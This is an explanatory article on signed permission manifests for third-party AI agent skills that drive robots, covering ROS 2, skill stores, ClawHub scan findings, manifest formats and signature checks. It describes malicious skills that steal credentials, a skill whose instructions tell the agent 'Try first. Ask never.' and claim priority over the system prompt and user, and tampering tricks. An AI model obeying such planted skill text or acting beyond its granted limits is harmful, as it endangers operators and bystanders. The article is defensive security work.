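# Signed permission manifests for third-party AI skills that control robots and other physical devices

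## Third-party skills on machines that move, and the case for a signed manifest

A signed permission manifest is a file that ships with a piece of software and lists everything the software may use. The publisher signs the file cryptographically so that anyone can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. The computer that loads the software refuses any request the list does not cover. Android phones have handled apps in roughly this way for years. Manifests could also govern a newer kind of software, add-ons by outside developers for AI agents that control robots, locks, valves and other equipment that can hurt people.

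An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out by calling other software and checks the result, until the task seems finished. The functions it can call are its tools, which might read a file or turn a wheel. A skill is an installable add-on that gives the agent a new ability. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security study of public skill collections, describes the usual form of a skill as a text file of instructions, which the model reads, and optional helper scripts, which the computer runs. A publisher can hide something harmful in either the instructions or the scripts.

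An actuator is a part, such as a motor, gripper, lock or valve, that turns a command into a physical effect. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the robot and decides what a skill may do on it. The host is the software on or near the robot that loads skills and passes their commands to the actuators.

### From a sentence to a motor

One common way for agents to connect to external software is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. A separate program, the MCP server, offers a list of tools, and the agent calls them by sending short structured messages. Liu and colleagues distinguish MCP tools, which run on a server that someone else administers, from skills, which run on the user's own machine with the user's privileges. This distinction is less clear on robots. For example, AgenticROS, an open-source project that connects agents to robots, includes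 an MCP server that users start on their own computer, according to its README, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms (2026).

The common software framework on the robot's side is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. It is a set of open-source libraries and conventions that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A robot's software consists of many small programs called nodes. One node reads the laser scanner, for example, and another drives the wheels. Nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. A node publishes messages on a topic, and any node that needs them subscribes to it. Many mobile robots receive driving commands on a topic named /cmd_vel. Each message gives a linear velocity and an angular velocity, for example 0.2 metres per second forward and no turn. Unless the operator has switched on ROS 2's optional access control, any node can publish on that topic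 and drive the robot. ROS 2 also has services (a request and a reply), actions (longer jobs, such as navigating to a point) and parameters (a node's settings). Engineers call the network of nodes and connections the graph.

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, describe the full path of a command. ROSClaw links ROS 2 to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and its developers have run it on a wheeled robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid. When an operator types "move forward 1 metre", ROSClaw has already identified the robot's available topics, services and actions and put them in the model's prompt, together with the speed limits. The model picks the publishing tool and fills in the topic and velocity. Before the tool runs, code intercepts the call and checks it against a list of permitted interfaces and the speed limits, which on the wheeled robot were 1.0 metre per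 second and 1.5 radians per second. If the call fails, the model receives the reason and has to replan. If it passes, the message goes out on /cmd_vel and the robot's own driver software turns it into wheel motion. Model inference takes one to three seconds, and the slowest transport adds at most a tenth of a second. A separate emergency stop works independently of the agent. Even so, the community bulletin *ROS News for the Week of February 23rd, 2026* (2026) announced ROSClaw with a reminder that robots can be dangerous.

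A skill can enter this path at two points. Its text enters where the model chooses a tool, and the outcome there depends on both the model and the text. Cardenas and colleagues tested models with identical prompts, limits and hardware, and found up to 4.8-fold differences in how often the models proposed actions outside the permitted set. Reading a skill's instructions therefore will not reveal which commands they will produce, which is a good reason to check the commands.

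Matthieu's *AgenticROS* describes a system that loads skill packages at startup, each of which registers its own tools. The reference example uses a depth camera to make a robot follow a person. The code behind such a tool plausibly sends a long stream of velocity commands after a single call from the model. A check applied only to tool calls would cover the request to start following but might miss the velocity commands.

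ROSClaw and AgenticROS both use "manifest" for a list of what the robot can do, which the model reads to plan. Cardenas and colleagues state that this list informs the model and authorises nothing. A permission manifest instead lists what one skill may use.

### The robot skill stores

Companies began opening stores for robot software in earnest in the winter of 2025–26. El.kz's *Robots are beginning to learn new skills through apps* (2026) reported that OpenMind, a robotics software company, had one live by 30 January 2026. It served machines from ten manufacturers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and held five apps. OpenMind had built all five, but outside developers could add their own.

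Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, announced its store in December 2025. Users could upload trained movements and install other people's with a single click, according to EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025). The store officially opened as UniStore on 7 May 2026. Accounts differ on what it supports. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) lists the G1 humanoid as the only compatible robot, while Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак* adds a second humanoid and two robot dogs, and counts 24 actions at launch. That same week Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, launched a store with around 200 apps for its small Reachy Mini robot. According to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026), anyone can add an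 app, and about 10,000 of the robots were with customers or on the way.

The most recent launch was the Skill Store, which the robot maker LimX Dynamics presented in Shenzhen on 30 November 2026. The founder, Zhang Wei, asked a robot to hand him the water on the table, but it could not. After he uploaded a grasping skill through the store, the robot picked up the water and passed it to him. *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, adds that users can upload skills as well as download them, and that the company's tools let people without programming experience make their own.

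These stores do not all distribute the same thing. RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots* describes an action on UniStore, where RoboStore is a reseller, as a packaged sequence of motion and logic that the owner starts from a phone app. LimX's demonstration, in which a downloaded ability meets a request made in ordinary language, is much closer to a full skill, meaning an add-on that a language model decides to use.

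Very little is public about what a downloaded skill is allowed to do on these robots. The launch reports on OpenMind, Unitree and LimX mention no permission system. RoboStore's outline of Unitree's developer manual covers package structure, uploading and version management, but has no entry for permissions. This is weak evidence, since launch coverage tends to omit permissions and the manuals may cover them. But a buyer who relied on the coverage would not know whether a dance routine can also use the microphone.

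The README for AgenticROS, which is open source, invites developers to publish skills on the project's marketplace, where others can install them with one command. It mentions no review of these skills, but it does note that recent versions of OpenClaw silently drop any tool that a plugin registers without declaring it. This is a limited form of default deny, the rule that a host refuses anything not expressly allowed. But the list of declared tools can hold only names, so it can't set limits on speed or distance, and AgenticROS's own command-line program updates it when the user adds a skill. The operator therefore gets a record of the tools a skill added without having decided what the skill may do.

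The forum thread *Working on a New AgenticROS Physical AI ROS Robot* announced the marketplace. The robot in the video was tall and stood on a small wheeled base. A reader asked whether anything independent of the agent could refuse a motion command because of the robot's tilt, its speed or an obstacle in its way, and how well such a check would work as more skills were added.

### What ClawHub's scans found

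ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and some of them give an AI agent control of an entire robot. ClawHub scans the skills it lists. According to OpenClaw, a reviewing AI agent issues a verdict after reading the output of three scanners: the project's own code analysis, the antivirus service VirusTotal, and SkillSpector, an Nvidia tool that looks for risks specific to agents. The scan does not run the skill, so its findings are based only on reading the skill's text and code.

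The listing for Kamath's *ROS 2 Skill* recommends it for "ANY ROS 2 robot task". ClawHub's audit, *ROS 2 Skill* (2026), dated 10 May 2026, gave it a warning. The scanner classified it as a genuine robot-control tool but objected to its instructions, which include the line "Try first. Ask never.", grant the agent the full ROS 2 graph, and are described as absolute, above the system prompt and the user's own requests. Other findings concerned background processes that the agent may kill and restart unprompted, and an optional link that can post the robot's camera images to the chat service Discord, using an access token not declared in the skill's registry entry. ClawHub advised users to require explicit confirmation before any movement.

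A second skill, listed as ROS, drew a warning the same day. ClawHub's *ROS* (2026) noted broad power to move or reconfigure robots without visible safety limits. In a separate and fuller audit, ClawHub's *ROS*, SkillSpector reported with 95% confidence that the skill exposes shell commands able to move robots, call services and change parameters, yet declares no permissions. All 64 antivirus engines passed the same skill as clean. Antivirus software checks for malicious code, and a few lines that publish a velocity are ordinary code whose danger depends on the robot and who is standing in front of it.

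In a third case, ClawHub's *NWO Robotics* skill controls robots through a vendor's web service. According to its README, the skill processes only commands on an approved list, but the scanner found that the code forwards anything it does not recognise to a general "plan and execute" function. If the publisher had based a manifest on that README, it would have been false.

All three skills seem to come from people who wanted their robots to do things and gave little thought to limits, rather than from attackers. A manifest has to handle careless publishers as well as hostile ones.

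### What attackers have done with skills

In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The Hacker News reported that a publisher needed only a GitHub account at least one week old.

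A typical ClawHavoc skill was disguised as something useful, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser. Under "Prerequisites", its documentation listed another program to download and run first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the month. It collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other computers.

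Koi sells protection against malicious skills, and its rate of about 12% should not be generalized to all skills. Liu and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two other collections and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Their test was much stricter than Koi's, because a skill had to misbehave while running in an isolated environment and two researchers then had to agree that the behaviour was deliberate. In both studies, a single actor was behind most of the malicious skills (335 of Koi's 341 and 54% of Liu and colleagues' 157), so one determined publisher can add many malicious skills to an open market.

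In 338 of the 341 skills in Koi's breakdown, the damage came from a separate program that the skill's text told the agent or user to run. If the agent ran it, a host that refused shell commands not listed in a manifest would have stopped it. If the user pasted the command into a terminal, a manifest would have had no effect, because the command didn't go through the agent's host. The other three skills carried the attack in their own code. Two hid a line that opened the computer to a remote attacker during a normal market search, and one, a supposed weather tool, read the agent's stored credentials and sent them to an outside address. A manifest is meant to prevent attacks like these three, because a weather skill, for example, has no reason to list the credentials file.

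ClawHavoc stole data but did not move any machines. Liu and colleagues' criteria for malice range from credential theft to hidden functionality but include no physical effects, so their study would have had no separate category for a skill that swung a robot arm at someone. Neither study documents a physical injury or broken equipment. For now, the case for caution with robots rests on two better-established facts: attackers publish skills in open markets, and at least one of those markets also carries skills that can control a robot.

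### The argument for a manifest, in six premises

*Least privilege* is the old computer security rule of giving each component only the permissions its task requires, in case it turns out to be hostile or broken. The person-following skill needs the depth camera and the ability to drive slowly, but not the arm, the stored passwords or the motor controller's settings.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that installing a skill on an agent platform typically lets it do everything the local user can do, with little scrutiny. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, which is power a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task.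 On a robot, it can include access to the whole ROS 2 graph.

The *blast radius* of a component is the most damage it could do if it were malicious or faulty. A manifest is meant to reduce that damage in advance. It lists the named capabilities the skill requests, with any limits on each. The operator decides what to grant, which may be less than the full list. An enforcement point then checks each command against the grant and can block those it doesn't permit. If this works, the operator can install an unknown developer's skill without having to trust the developer, because even a malicious skill can do no more than the grant permits.

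That conclusion follows only if six things are true.

1. **The manifest's vocabulary can express the limits that matter.** A list of tool names can allow driving or forbid it. It cannot hold a skill to walking pace near people, and on a robot that may be the limit the operator cares about most.

2. **What runs is what the publisher signed.** Someone may tamper with a skill after its review. A skill may also fetch new code while it runs, as the two backdoored market tools did, and then the signature covers only the part that does the fetching.

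3. **Every command passes the enforcement point.** ROSClaw checks the agent's tool calls. Code that publishes on /cmd_vel by some other route would never meet that check, however strict the rules behind it.

4. **The grant is no wider than the task needs.** A manifest for the ROS 2 Skill could truthfully list the entire graph, and an operator in a hurry could approve it. The signature would be valid and the protection close to nil.

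5. **The host attributes each command to the skill that caused it.** ROSClaw's permitted list belongs to the robot, so every skill on that robot shares it. Once each skill has a grant of its own, the host must know which one applies. That is hard when a single model has read the instructions of five skills and then sends one command to a door lock.

6. **Permitted commands cannot add up to unacceptable harm.** Each step of a slow drive may respect the speed limit, and the last one may still take the robot over the top of a staircase. The first five premises keep a skill inside its grant. Only this one makes the grant itself safe, and it depends on the robot's weight, reach and surroundings as much as on any software.

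## What a manifest declares

A host can enforce a limit only if the manifest has a field for it. Published formats for ordinary software have fields for files and web addresses but none for motors, while those for robots mostly describe the skill and leave its limits to other parts of the system. Lines that look alike can serve very different purposes, so comparing the formats takes some care.

### Four things one line can mean

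The line `arm: true` in a manifest could be a description, meaning that the skill works with an arm. It could be a request, in which the publisher asks for permission to move the arm, or a grant, in which the operator has given that permission. It could also be a "capability" in the older computer science sense, a kind of key that lets the program holding it use the arm.

Descriptions help people and models choose a skill. *A reference model for common understanding of capabilities and skills* (Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers in industrial automation use both "capability" and "skill" for a function of a piece of equipment. A machine with a drilling capability can drill, but it may not have permission to drill today. The lists that ROSClaw and AgenticROS give the model are descriptions too.

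Requests and grants come from different people, so it makes sense to store them separately. In *mur-common 2.22.4*, a small library for agent skills, one field holds the capabilities a skill declares, and another holds the trust level that the user's trust store sets at installation. *AEM Manifest Schema* documents the Agent Extension Manifest, a format in which the publisher's manifest states the permissions and a separate policy file determines how the host treats them. Signatures make this separation necessary. If an operator halved a speed limit by editing the publisher's signed file, the change would invalidate the signature, so the lower limit has to be stored elsewhere.

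In the older sense, a capability is "a token, ticket, or key", as Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) puts it. It is a small data structure that identifies one object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Levy lists a conceptual design from MIT dated 1966. A program that wants to write to a file passes its capability for the file as part of the call. The capability identifies the file and proves that the program may write to it. A program without one cannot even name the file. Because possession is enough to gain access, the system must prevent programs from altering the bits of a capability, or they could forge access to anything. A program may pass another program its capability or a weaker copy, such as one that only permits reading.

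A line in a manifest has none of these properties. Anyone can type it, and copying it gives no access. A skill whose manifest omits the wheels can still try to drive them, and the host has to catch the attempt by checking its records. A robot host could combine the two ideas by issuing tokens once the operator has approved a manifest. The restocking skill would get a token for the arm but none for the wheels, so it could not address the wheels. In agent skill manifests, though, "capability" usually means, more loosely, a named power, such as moving the arm, with any limits on it.

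### The OWASP format, field by field

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, last updated its *Universal Skill Format v1.0* in April 2026. The format is meant to preserve a skill's permissions when the skill moves between agent platforms. The sample manifest opens with descriptive fields, which give the skill's name, version, platforms and description, followed by the author's name, web identity and public signing key.

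Under `files`, the sample skill's `permissions` block requests read and write access to a single settings file. The `deny_write` line blocks changes to SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, which OWASP considers critical to the agent's identity. A skill that rewrote an agent's memory or standing instructions could continue to influence the agent after the user removed the skill. On a host that refuses every unlisted write, `deny_write` would be redundant in this sample, but it would matter for a skill that requested write access to a whole folder.

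The sample's `network` field allows one web address and uses an asterisk to deny all others. The line `shell: false` means the skill does not request shell access, and `tools` lists the two agent tools it does request, one for fetching web pages and one for reading files.

The next block, `requires`, lists programs the skill needs, including curl, which fetches web pages from the command line. The manifest also sets `shell: false`, but a program can start curl without opening a shell, so the host has to decide whether that setting forbids it. The Agent Extension Manifest avoids this ambiguity with one yes-or-no field for shells and another for launching any other program.

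Two fields in the sample concern risk. `risk_tier`, which OWASP intends for automated approvals, is set to L1. `scan_status` gives a scanner's name, a date and the result, "pass". Both fields are in the same file as the publisher's own statements, and OWASP does not specify who should fill them in, so an operator who automatically approves every L1 skill may be relying on the publisher's assessment of its own work.

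The fields `content_hash` and `signature` do not affect what the skill is permitted to do. OWASP recommends a signature for production use but does not list it as a required field. All the validation rules use SHOULD, which in technical standards marks a recommendation that implementers can depart from for good reason.

For a robot, premise 1 fails here because no manifest field names an actuator. The closest field is `tools`, where a publisher could list `move_arm` but could not set limits on it. AgenticROS's list of declared tools has the same gap. General-purpose tools make this worse. ROSClaw's publishing tool takes the topic as an argument, so a manifest that listed the tool by name would request permission for driving, arm motion and anything else the tool can reach.

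The Agent Extension Manifest has no physical fields either, and a publisher can't add one such as `max_speed` because the validator rejects any field it does not recognise. This strictness prevents a host from silently ignoring a limit whose name the publisher has misspelt. AgentBound, an access-control system for MCP servers, defines permissions for cameras and files but none for motors.

### Zones, distance and force

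*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest for robots. An embodied capability module (ECM) is a packaged robot ability, such as navigating or grasping. Each module declares its inputs and outputs, the conditions under which it works, the hardware it needs, its permissions, its behaviour after a failure and its compatibility with other versions.

The permissions cover much of what the software formats lack. Physical permissions include which zones a robot may enter, how close it may come to people and how much force it may use. Operational permissions cover irreversible actions, high-force operations and safety-critical manoeuvres. Other permissions cover data and networks, and the manifest also has a field for logging and review.

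One of their scenarios is a robot that fetches a medical instrument and hands it to a clinician. The handover module requests permission to work within 0.5 metres of a person, but the robot's current policy only grants navigation in corridors. A check that compares the request with the policy can find this gap before the robot sets off. Qin and colleagues write the installation check for a module *e*, on a robot's runtime *R* under a policy *P*, as a set of conditions that must all hold:

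InstallCompat(*e*, *R*, *P*) = DepSat(*e*, *R*) ∧ ResSat(*e*, *R*) ∧ PermSat(*e*, *P*) ∧ Complete(*e*) ∧ LockSafe(*e*, *R*)

ResSat is true if the robot has the sensors, actuators and computing power the module needs. PermSat is true if the policy allows every permission the module requests. A grasping module can pass ResSat on any robot with a suitable arm and still fail PermSat because the operator does not want it near people. The remaining conditions are that the module's software dependencies are available, that the manifest is complete, and that no installed module has exclusive use of the same part. The system checks permissions again at each call. A new version that asks for more permissions needs fresh approval, even if its inputs and outputs are unchanged.

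The vocabulary is still imprecise in places. For a grasping module, the sample value is `human_prox: 0.5m`. This could mean that the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, which fits the phrase "proximity limits". It could also mean nearly the opposite, that the robot may come closer than half a metre, which is the permission the handover module requests. The field also doesn't specify whether to measure from the robot's base or from its hand. The sample manifest for a navigation module is coarser still, with only two permissions, `motion_permission: true` and `restricted_zone_access: false`, and no coordinates, speeds or forces.

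The prototype compares declarations and treats them as true. While the robot runs, a separate validator checks things like whether the preconditions hold and the sensors are available, but Qin and colleagues describe no check that measures the arm's distance from a person. A module that declared a distance of half a metre and then moved the arm to within ten centimetres of someone could pass every check they describe.

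Most of the evidence for this format concerns fields other than permissions. Qin and colleagues reconstructed manifests for existing ROS software and tested whether comparing them would have predicted integration failures that other developers had documented. The method predicted 10 of 32 failures (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while no simpler check they tested predicted more than 19% in either. The advantage came from predicting hardware conflicts, such as two modules both claiming /cmd_vel, and interface changes between versions. Qin and colleagues call the permission fields "forward-looking", and neither collection contained a documented permission failure between modules. The lack of such failures is weak evidence against the permission fields, because access control is optional in ROS 2 and a robot that doesn't use it can't have permission failures. The collections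 also record ordinary bugs and include no hostile skills.

### What OpenRAL's manifests control

OpenRAL, an open-source system for running AI models on robots, already distributes skills with manifests. A language model called the reasoner picks a skill, and a safety supervisor is supposed to check the resulting motion. Its manifests show what developers write down when they need a skill to load and run.

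| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `actions`, `objects`, `scenes` | pick, place; block, pot, cup, hammer; tabletop | Describes the skill |
| `embodiment_tags` | `franka_panda`, a robot arm | Hides the skill from the reasoner on other robots |
| `capabilities_required` | `has_vision: true` | Filters out the skill on robots without a camera |
| `actuators_required` | empty, for a text-only skill | States what hardware the skill needs |
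| `license` | non-commercial | The operator must change a setting to accept it |
| `chunk_size` | 1, for motion planners | The schema rejects any other value |

The `capabilities_required` field lists what the robot must have, though it is easy to misread as a permission. In OpenRAL's *rskill-playbook-verify_outcome*, a set of written instructions for checking whether a task succeeded, it means only that the robot must have a camera. The skill needs no actuators, and OpenRAL states that it has no authority to move anything. But the host inserts the skill's text into the reasoner's prompt, and the reasoner can call skills that move the robot.

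A check on commands alone could not enforce the `objects` list in OpenRAL's *rskill-smolvla-robotwin*, although that field also sounds like a restriction. The skill is a trained model that controls two arms by outputting batches of 50 commands, each with 14 joint positions. Those positions don't show whether an arm is holding a cup or a hammer. The package closest to shelf restocking, OpenRAL's *rskill-pi05-so101-pickplace-nf4*, picks up and places objects with a small arm. Its manifest summary lists the robot, the model and the number format of the weights, but no working area, speed or force.

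`chunk_size`, the number of commands in each batch, does more for safety than any other field in the table. According to OpenRAL's *rskill-moveit-joints*, a skill that plans arm movements, the supervisor checks only the first command in each batch. If the skill sent a whole movement as one batch, every position after the first would go unchecked. The schema therefore limits motion planners to one command per batch. The two trained models both produce batches of 50, and their documentation does not specify whether the host splits these before the check.

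Even then, OpenRAL's supervisor checks only whether each joint's position is in range. OpenRAL lists the lack of a speed limit as a known gap and relies on the planner to avoid collisions. The project's documents are inconsistent on this point, perhaps because they date from different stages of development. OpenRAL's forum announcement describes a safety kernel that denies by default and screens for collisions, while its organisation page lists the safety layer as only partly shipped.

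Driving is less protected than arm motion. With OpenRAL's *rskill-nav2-navigate-to-pose*, the navigation software sends velocity commands straight to the wheels, bypassing the supervisor. The manifest correctly lists the action `navigate`, but no part of OpenRAL checks the speed. By contrast, an operator must expressly consent before using a skill with a non-commercial licence.

### One command at four levels of detail

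A manifest could permit the command "move the gripper to the back of the second shelf at 0.4 metres per second" in a few words or in several lines of numbers. More detail rules out more bad commands but makes more work.

| Permission | What else it allows | Publisher's work | Reviewer's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May use the robot | Driving, and anything else the robot can do | Write one line | Read all the code and instructions | Decide whether to trust the publisher |
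| May move the arm | A full-speed swing in any direction | Name the part | Ask whether the task needs an arm | Consider everything within reach |
| May move the arm inside this box | A full-speed movement within the box | Work out the space the task needs | Compare the box with the task | Measure the site and keep people out of the box |
| May do so below this speed and force | Slow, gentle mistakes | Test the limits with real goods | Judge whether the numbers are plausible | Decide what is acceptable near people |

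A manifest that requests the whole robot is easy for the publisher to write, but an operator who grants the request gives the skill far more access than its task needs, a problem known as overprivilege. Naming only the arm takes little extra effort and excludes the wheels. It also helps a reviewer notice mismatches, such as a camera skill whose manifest lists the arm.

The box is a bigger step because it depends on both the task, which the publisher knows, and the room, which the operator knows. A box also needs a reference frame, meaning an agreed origin and set of axes, and robot developers often get frames wrong. Qin and colleagues cite an automated checker that found 190 frame inconsistencies in 180 public ROS projects. If the host measures a correct box from the wrong origin, it protects the wrong part of the room.

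Limits on individual joints, like those in OpenRAL, can't replace a box that limits where the hand can go. Imagine a flat arm with two links, each 0.4 metres long. If *a* is the shoulder angle and *b* the elbow angle, the hand is 0.4 cos *a* + 0.4 cos(*a* + *b*) metres in front of the shoulder. Suppose the operator wants the hand to go no further than 0.6 metres. It reaches 0.4 metres with the shoulder at 60° and the elbow at 0°, and also with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°. But joint ranges that allow both positions also allow 0° for both joints, which stretches the arm to 0.8 metres. To enforce the 0.6-metre limit, the enforcement point has to calculate the hand's position from all the joints together.

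Checking a speed limit requires comparing positions over time. At 20 position commands per second, a hand that must stay below 0.5 metres per second can move at most 2.5 centimetres from one command to the next. A check that looks at each position separately would miss a much larger jump between two positions inside the box. Force is even harder to check because a position command doesn't contain it, so the host needs a sensor or an estimate from the motor current.

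Each added level of detail also makes the manifest less portable. "May move the arm" makes sense on almost any robot with an arm, but a box that limits where the arm may move could suit one robot and be out of reach for another. The publisher could request the limits under which the skill was tested, and the operator could then tighten them for the site.

### A manifest for a shelf-restocking skill

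The following example manifest, in an invented format, is for a skill that restocks shop shelves using a one-armed wheeled robot. The operator's own software parks the robot in front of the shelf, and then the skill moves goods from a crate to the shelf.

```yaml
# Illustration only
skill: shelf-restock
version: 1.0.0
publisher: Example Robotics

requests:
  arm.move:
    frame: robot_base        # origin on the floor under the robot
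    box_m:
      forward: [0.30, 0.90]
      left:    [-0.40, 0.40]
      up:      [0.20, 1.60]
    applies_to: gripper
    max_speed_m_per_s: 0.5
  gripper.use:
    max_force_n: 40
  camera.read:
    device: front
  max_run_minutes: 10

content_hash: "sha256:..."
signature: "ed25519:..."
```

The operator might grant everything under `requests`, or limit the speed to 0.25 metres per second while the shop is open. The manifest lists neither the wheels nor the network, so a host that denies by default would refuse access to both. The skill could not, for example, send the camera's pictures to an outside server through the host.

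The box is 0.6 metres deep, 0.8 metres wide and 1.4 metres high. Its origin is the robot, so the publisher can specify the box without knowing the shop's layout, but the box also moves with the robot. If the robot faces a queue of customers, the box contains people. A frame fixed to the shelf would avoid this, but the host would then depend on the robot locating itself accurately. The limit also applies only to the gripper, so the elbow or the end of a long held object can leave the box.

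The publisher can estimate the grip force from the goods. A two-fingered gripper holds an object by friction, and the heaviest mass it can hold still is 2*μF*/*g*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *F* the force of each finger and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a coefficient of 0.3, a force of 40 newtons holds about 2.4 kilograms, enough for a large bottle of water with some margin for movement. The same force may crush a punnet of strawberries, and its effect on a person's finger depends on the shape of the gripper.

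The ten-minute limit prevents the skill from running unattended all night. But the manifest doesn't specify what the robot should do if time runs out while it is holding a bottle in mid-air. Stopping the motors and opening the gripper would have very different results. The sample navigation manifest from Qin and colleagues has a field for this, set to `brake_and_hold`, and a real restocking manifest would need a similar field.

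### What such fields cannot express

Suppose the shop sells scissors, and a child reaches towards the shelf while the robot is holding a pair. The gripper moves towards the child at 0.2 metres per second and opens. It stays inside the box and below the force limit, and the skill has been running for three minutes. Every command complies with the manifest, and the speed, position, force and running time would be the same if the robot were holding a sponge.

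To enforce the rule "do not hand scissors to a child", the host would have to recognise the scissors and the child, and determine that opening the gripper at that moment would hand the scissors over. A publisher could add a line such as `forbidden_objects: [scissors]`, but the rule would be only as reliable as the image recognition behind it. The ECM category of irreversible actions has a similar difficulty, because opening a gripper that holds a glass jar is harmless over a shelf but irreversible over a tiled floor.

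Fields work best for things the enforcement point can measure, such as position, speed, force and time. They can also cover some conditions on the surroundings. ECM manifests, for example, can require that the gripper is open or that the target is less than a metre away. A robot with a dependable sensor for people could stop whenever someone came near. That would protect the child in most cases, but the robot would also stop for everyone else, including an adult who wanted the scissors.

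In *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of security research on AI agents, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is general. Conventional security assumes that people can define acceptable behaviour precisely before they deploy a system. But an agent's behaviour takes shape while it runs, from the model's output, tool results, memory and often vague requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that security has to focus on limiting the authority people delegate to an agent. For the shop, this could mean keeping scissors out of the crate, or running the skill only when the shop is closed.

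## What the signature proves and what it does not

Premise 2 requires that what runs is what the publisher signed, because a manifest with good limits is of little use if the files on the robot aren't the ones the publisher released with it. None of the failures described below involved broken cryptography. In one, software skipped a check, and in the others, attackers changed something that a signature on the original package would not have covered.

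### Signing and checking a package

The publisher first runs every file in the package through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and no computer should be able to find a second file with the same one. The publisher has to include the text instructions and, if the skill contains a trained model, the model's weights, since these determine how the arm moves.

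The publisher then lists the hashes in the manifest, next to the permissions. For the restocking skill, the addition might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```yaml
files:
  SKILL.md:       "sha256:8c1e..."
  restock.py:     "sha256:41d7..."
  grasp_weights:  "sha256:b90a..."
```

The earlier sample had a single `content_hash` for the whole package. That also works, but a list of per-file hashes lets the host report which file has changed.

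Next the publisher signs the manifest. Signature schemes such as Ed25519 use a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The publisher's computer calculates the signature from the private key and the exact bytes of the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid one for a different manifest. A signature can't cover itself, so it either goes in a separate file or sits on a line that the format leaves out of the calculation.

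Before loading the skill, the host verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the list. If *m* is the manifest, *s* the signature, *K* the public key and *H* the hash function, the host accepts the package only if

Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true, and *H*(*fᵢ*) = *hᵢ* for every file *fᵢ* with listed hash *hᵢ*,

and if the package has no missing or unlisted files.

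The host needs to get the publisher's public key, *K*, from a source it already trusts. The OWASP format includes this key in the manifest, but a host that relied on that copy would accept a package in which an attacker had replaced the files, the key and the signature together. The host also has to load the same bytes it checked. If the agent can write to the skill's folder, something could edit `SKILL.md` after the check, so it is safer to copy the package to a protected folder first, then check and load it from there.

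### Why the files need hashes too

Suppose the publisher signs the permissions but leaves out the `files` block. `restock.py` contains these two lines:

```python
move_to(shelf_position)
open_gripper()
```

An attacker who can alter the download swaps them:

```python
open_gripper()
move_to(shelf_position)
```

The robot now drops the bottle, then moves its empty gripper to the shelf. The attacker hasn't changed the manifest, so its signature is still valid. The enforcement point also allows the actions, since the skill has permission to move the arm and open the gripper. If the signed manifest included the hash of `restock.py`, the host would compute a different hash for the altered file and refuse to load it.

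### What remains unproved

A package that passes every check contains the files listed in the manifest, and someone with the private key signed that manifest. This rules out tampering by a download mirror, a hosting company or anyone on the network who lacks the key.

A signature doesn't rule out a malicious publisher. The people behind ClawHavoc could have signed all 335 of their skills. Signed code can still contain bugs, and checking whether it matches its manifest requires other tools. A signature alone doesn't establish the publisher's name either. A certificate or a store's account records must connect the signing key to Example Robotics.

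Different people can sign different statements about the same skill:

| Signer | What the signature covers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The requested permissions and the file hashes | This package came from the holder of the publisher's key |
| Store | The same hashes, a verdict and a date | The store reviewed these exact files |
| Operator | The grant and the hash of the manifest | The skill may use these powers on this robot |

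Only the operator's signature authorises anything, and ROS 2 already uses operator-signed permission files. The OWASP sample might let the publisher write "pass" on the store's behalf, which the store can prevent by signing its verdict with its own key.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA publishes signed skills that teach agents to use its own software. Its product teams write the skills, and NVIDIA scans them with SkillSpector, signs them and adds them to a catalogue that it synchronises daily. Each skill has a separate signature file, `skill.oms.sig`, which covers every file and subfolder. To check a package, developers download NVIDIA's root certificate, install an open-source verifier and run one command.

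Each skill also comes with a machine-readable "skill card" describing its author, licence, dependencies and known risks. In NVIDIA's example, a developer can use the card to find out what a route-planning skill accesses besides the planning service. The card doesn't restrict the skill, and NVIDIA leaves control of files and networks to separate products.

NVIDIA describes the signing as an experiment, and its sample command includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`. With that option, the verifier still detects changes to signed files but accepts packages that also contain unsigned ones. An attacker could exploit this by adding a file called `json.py`. Python normally looks for modules in a script's own folder first, so the script could load the attacker's file instead of Python's standard `json` module. A robot host would do better to refuse packages with unsigned files.

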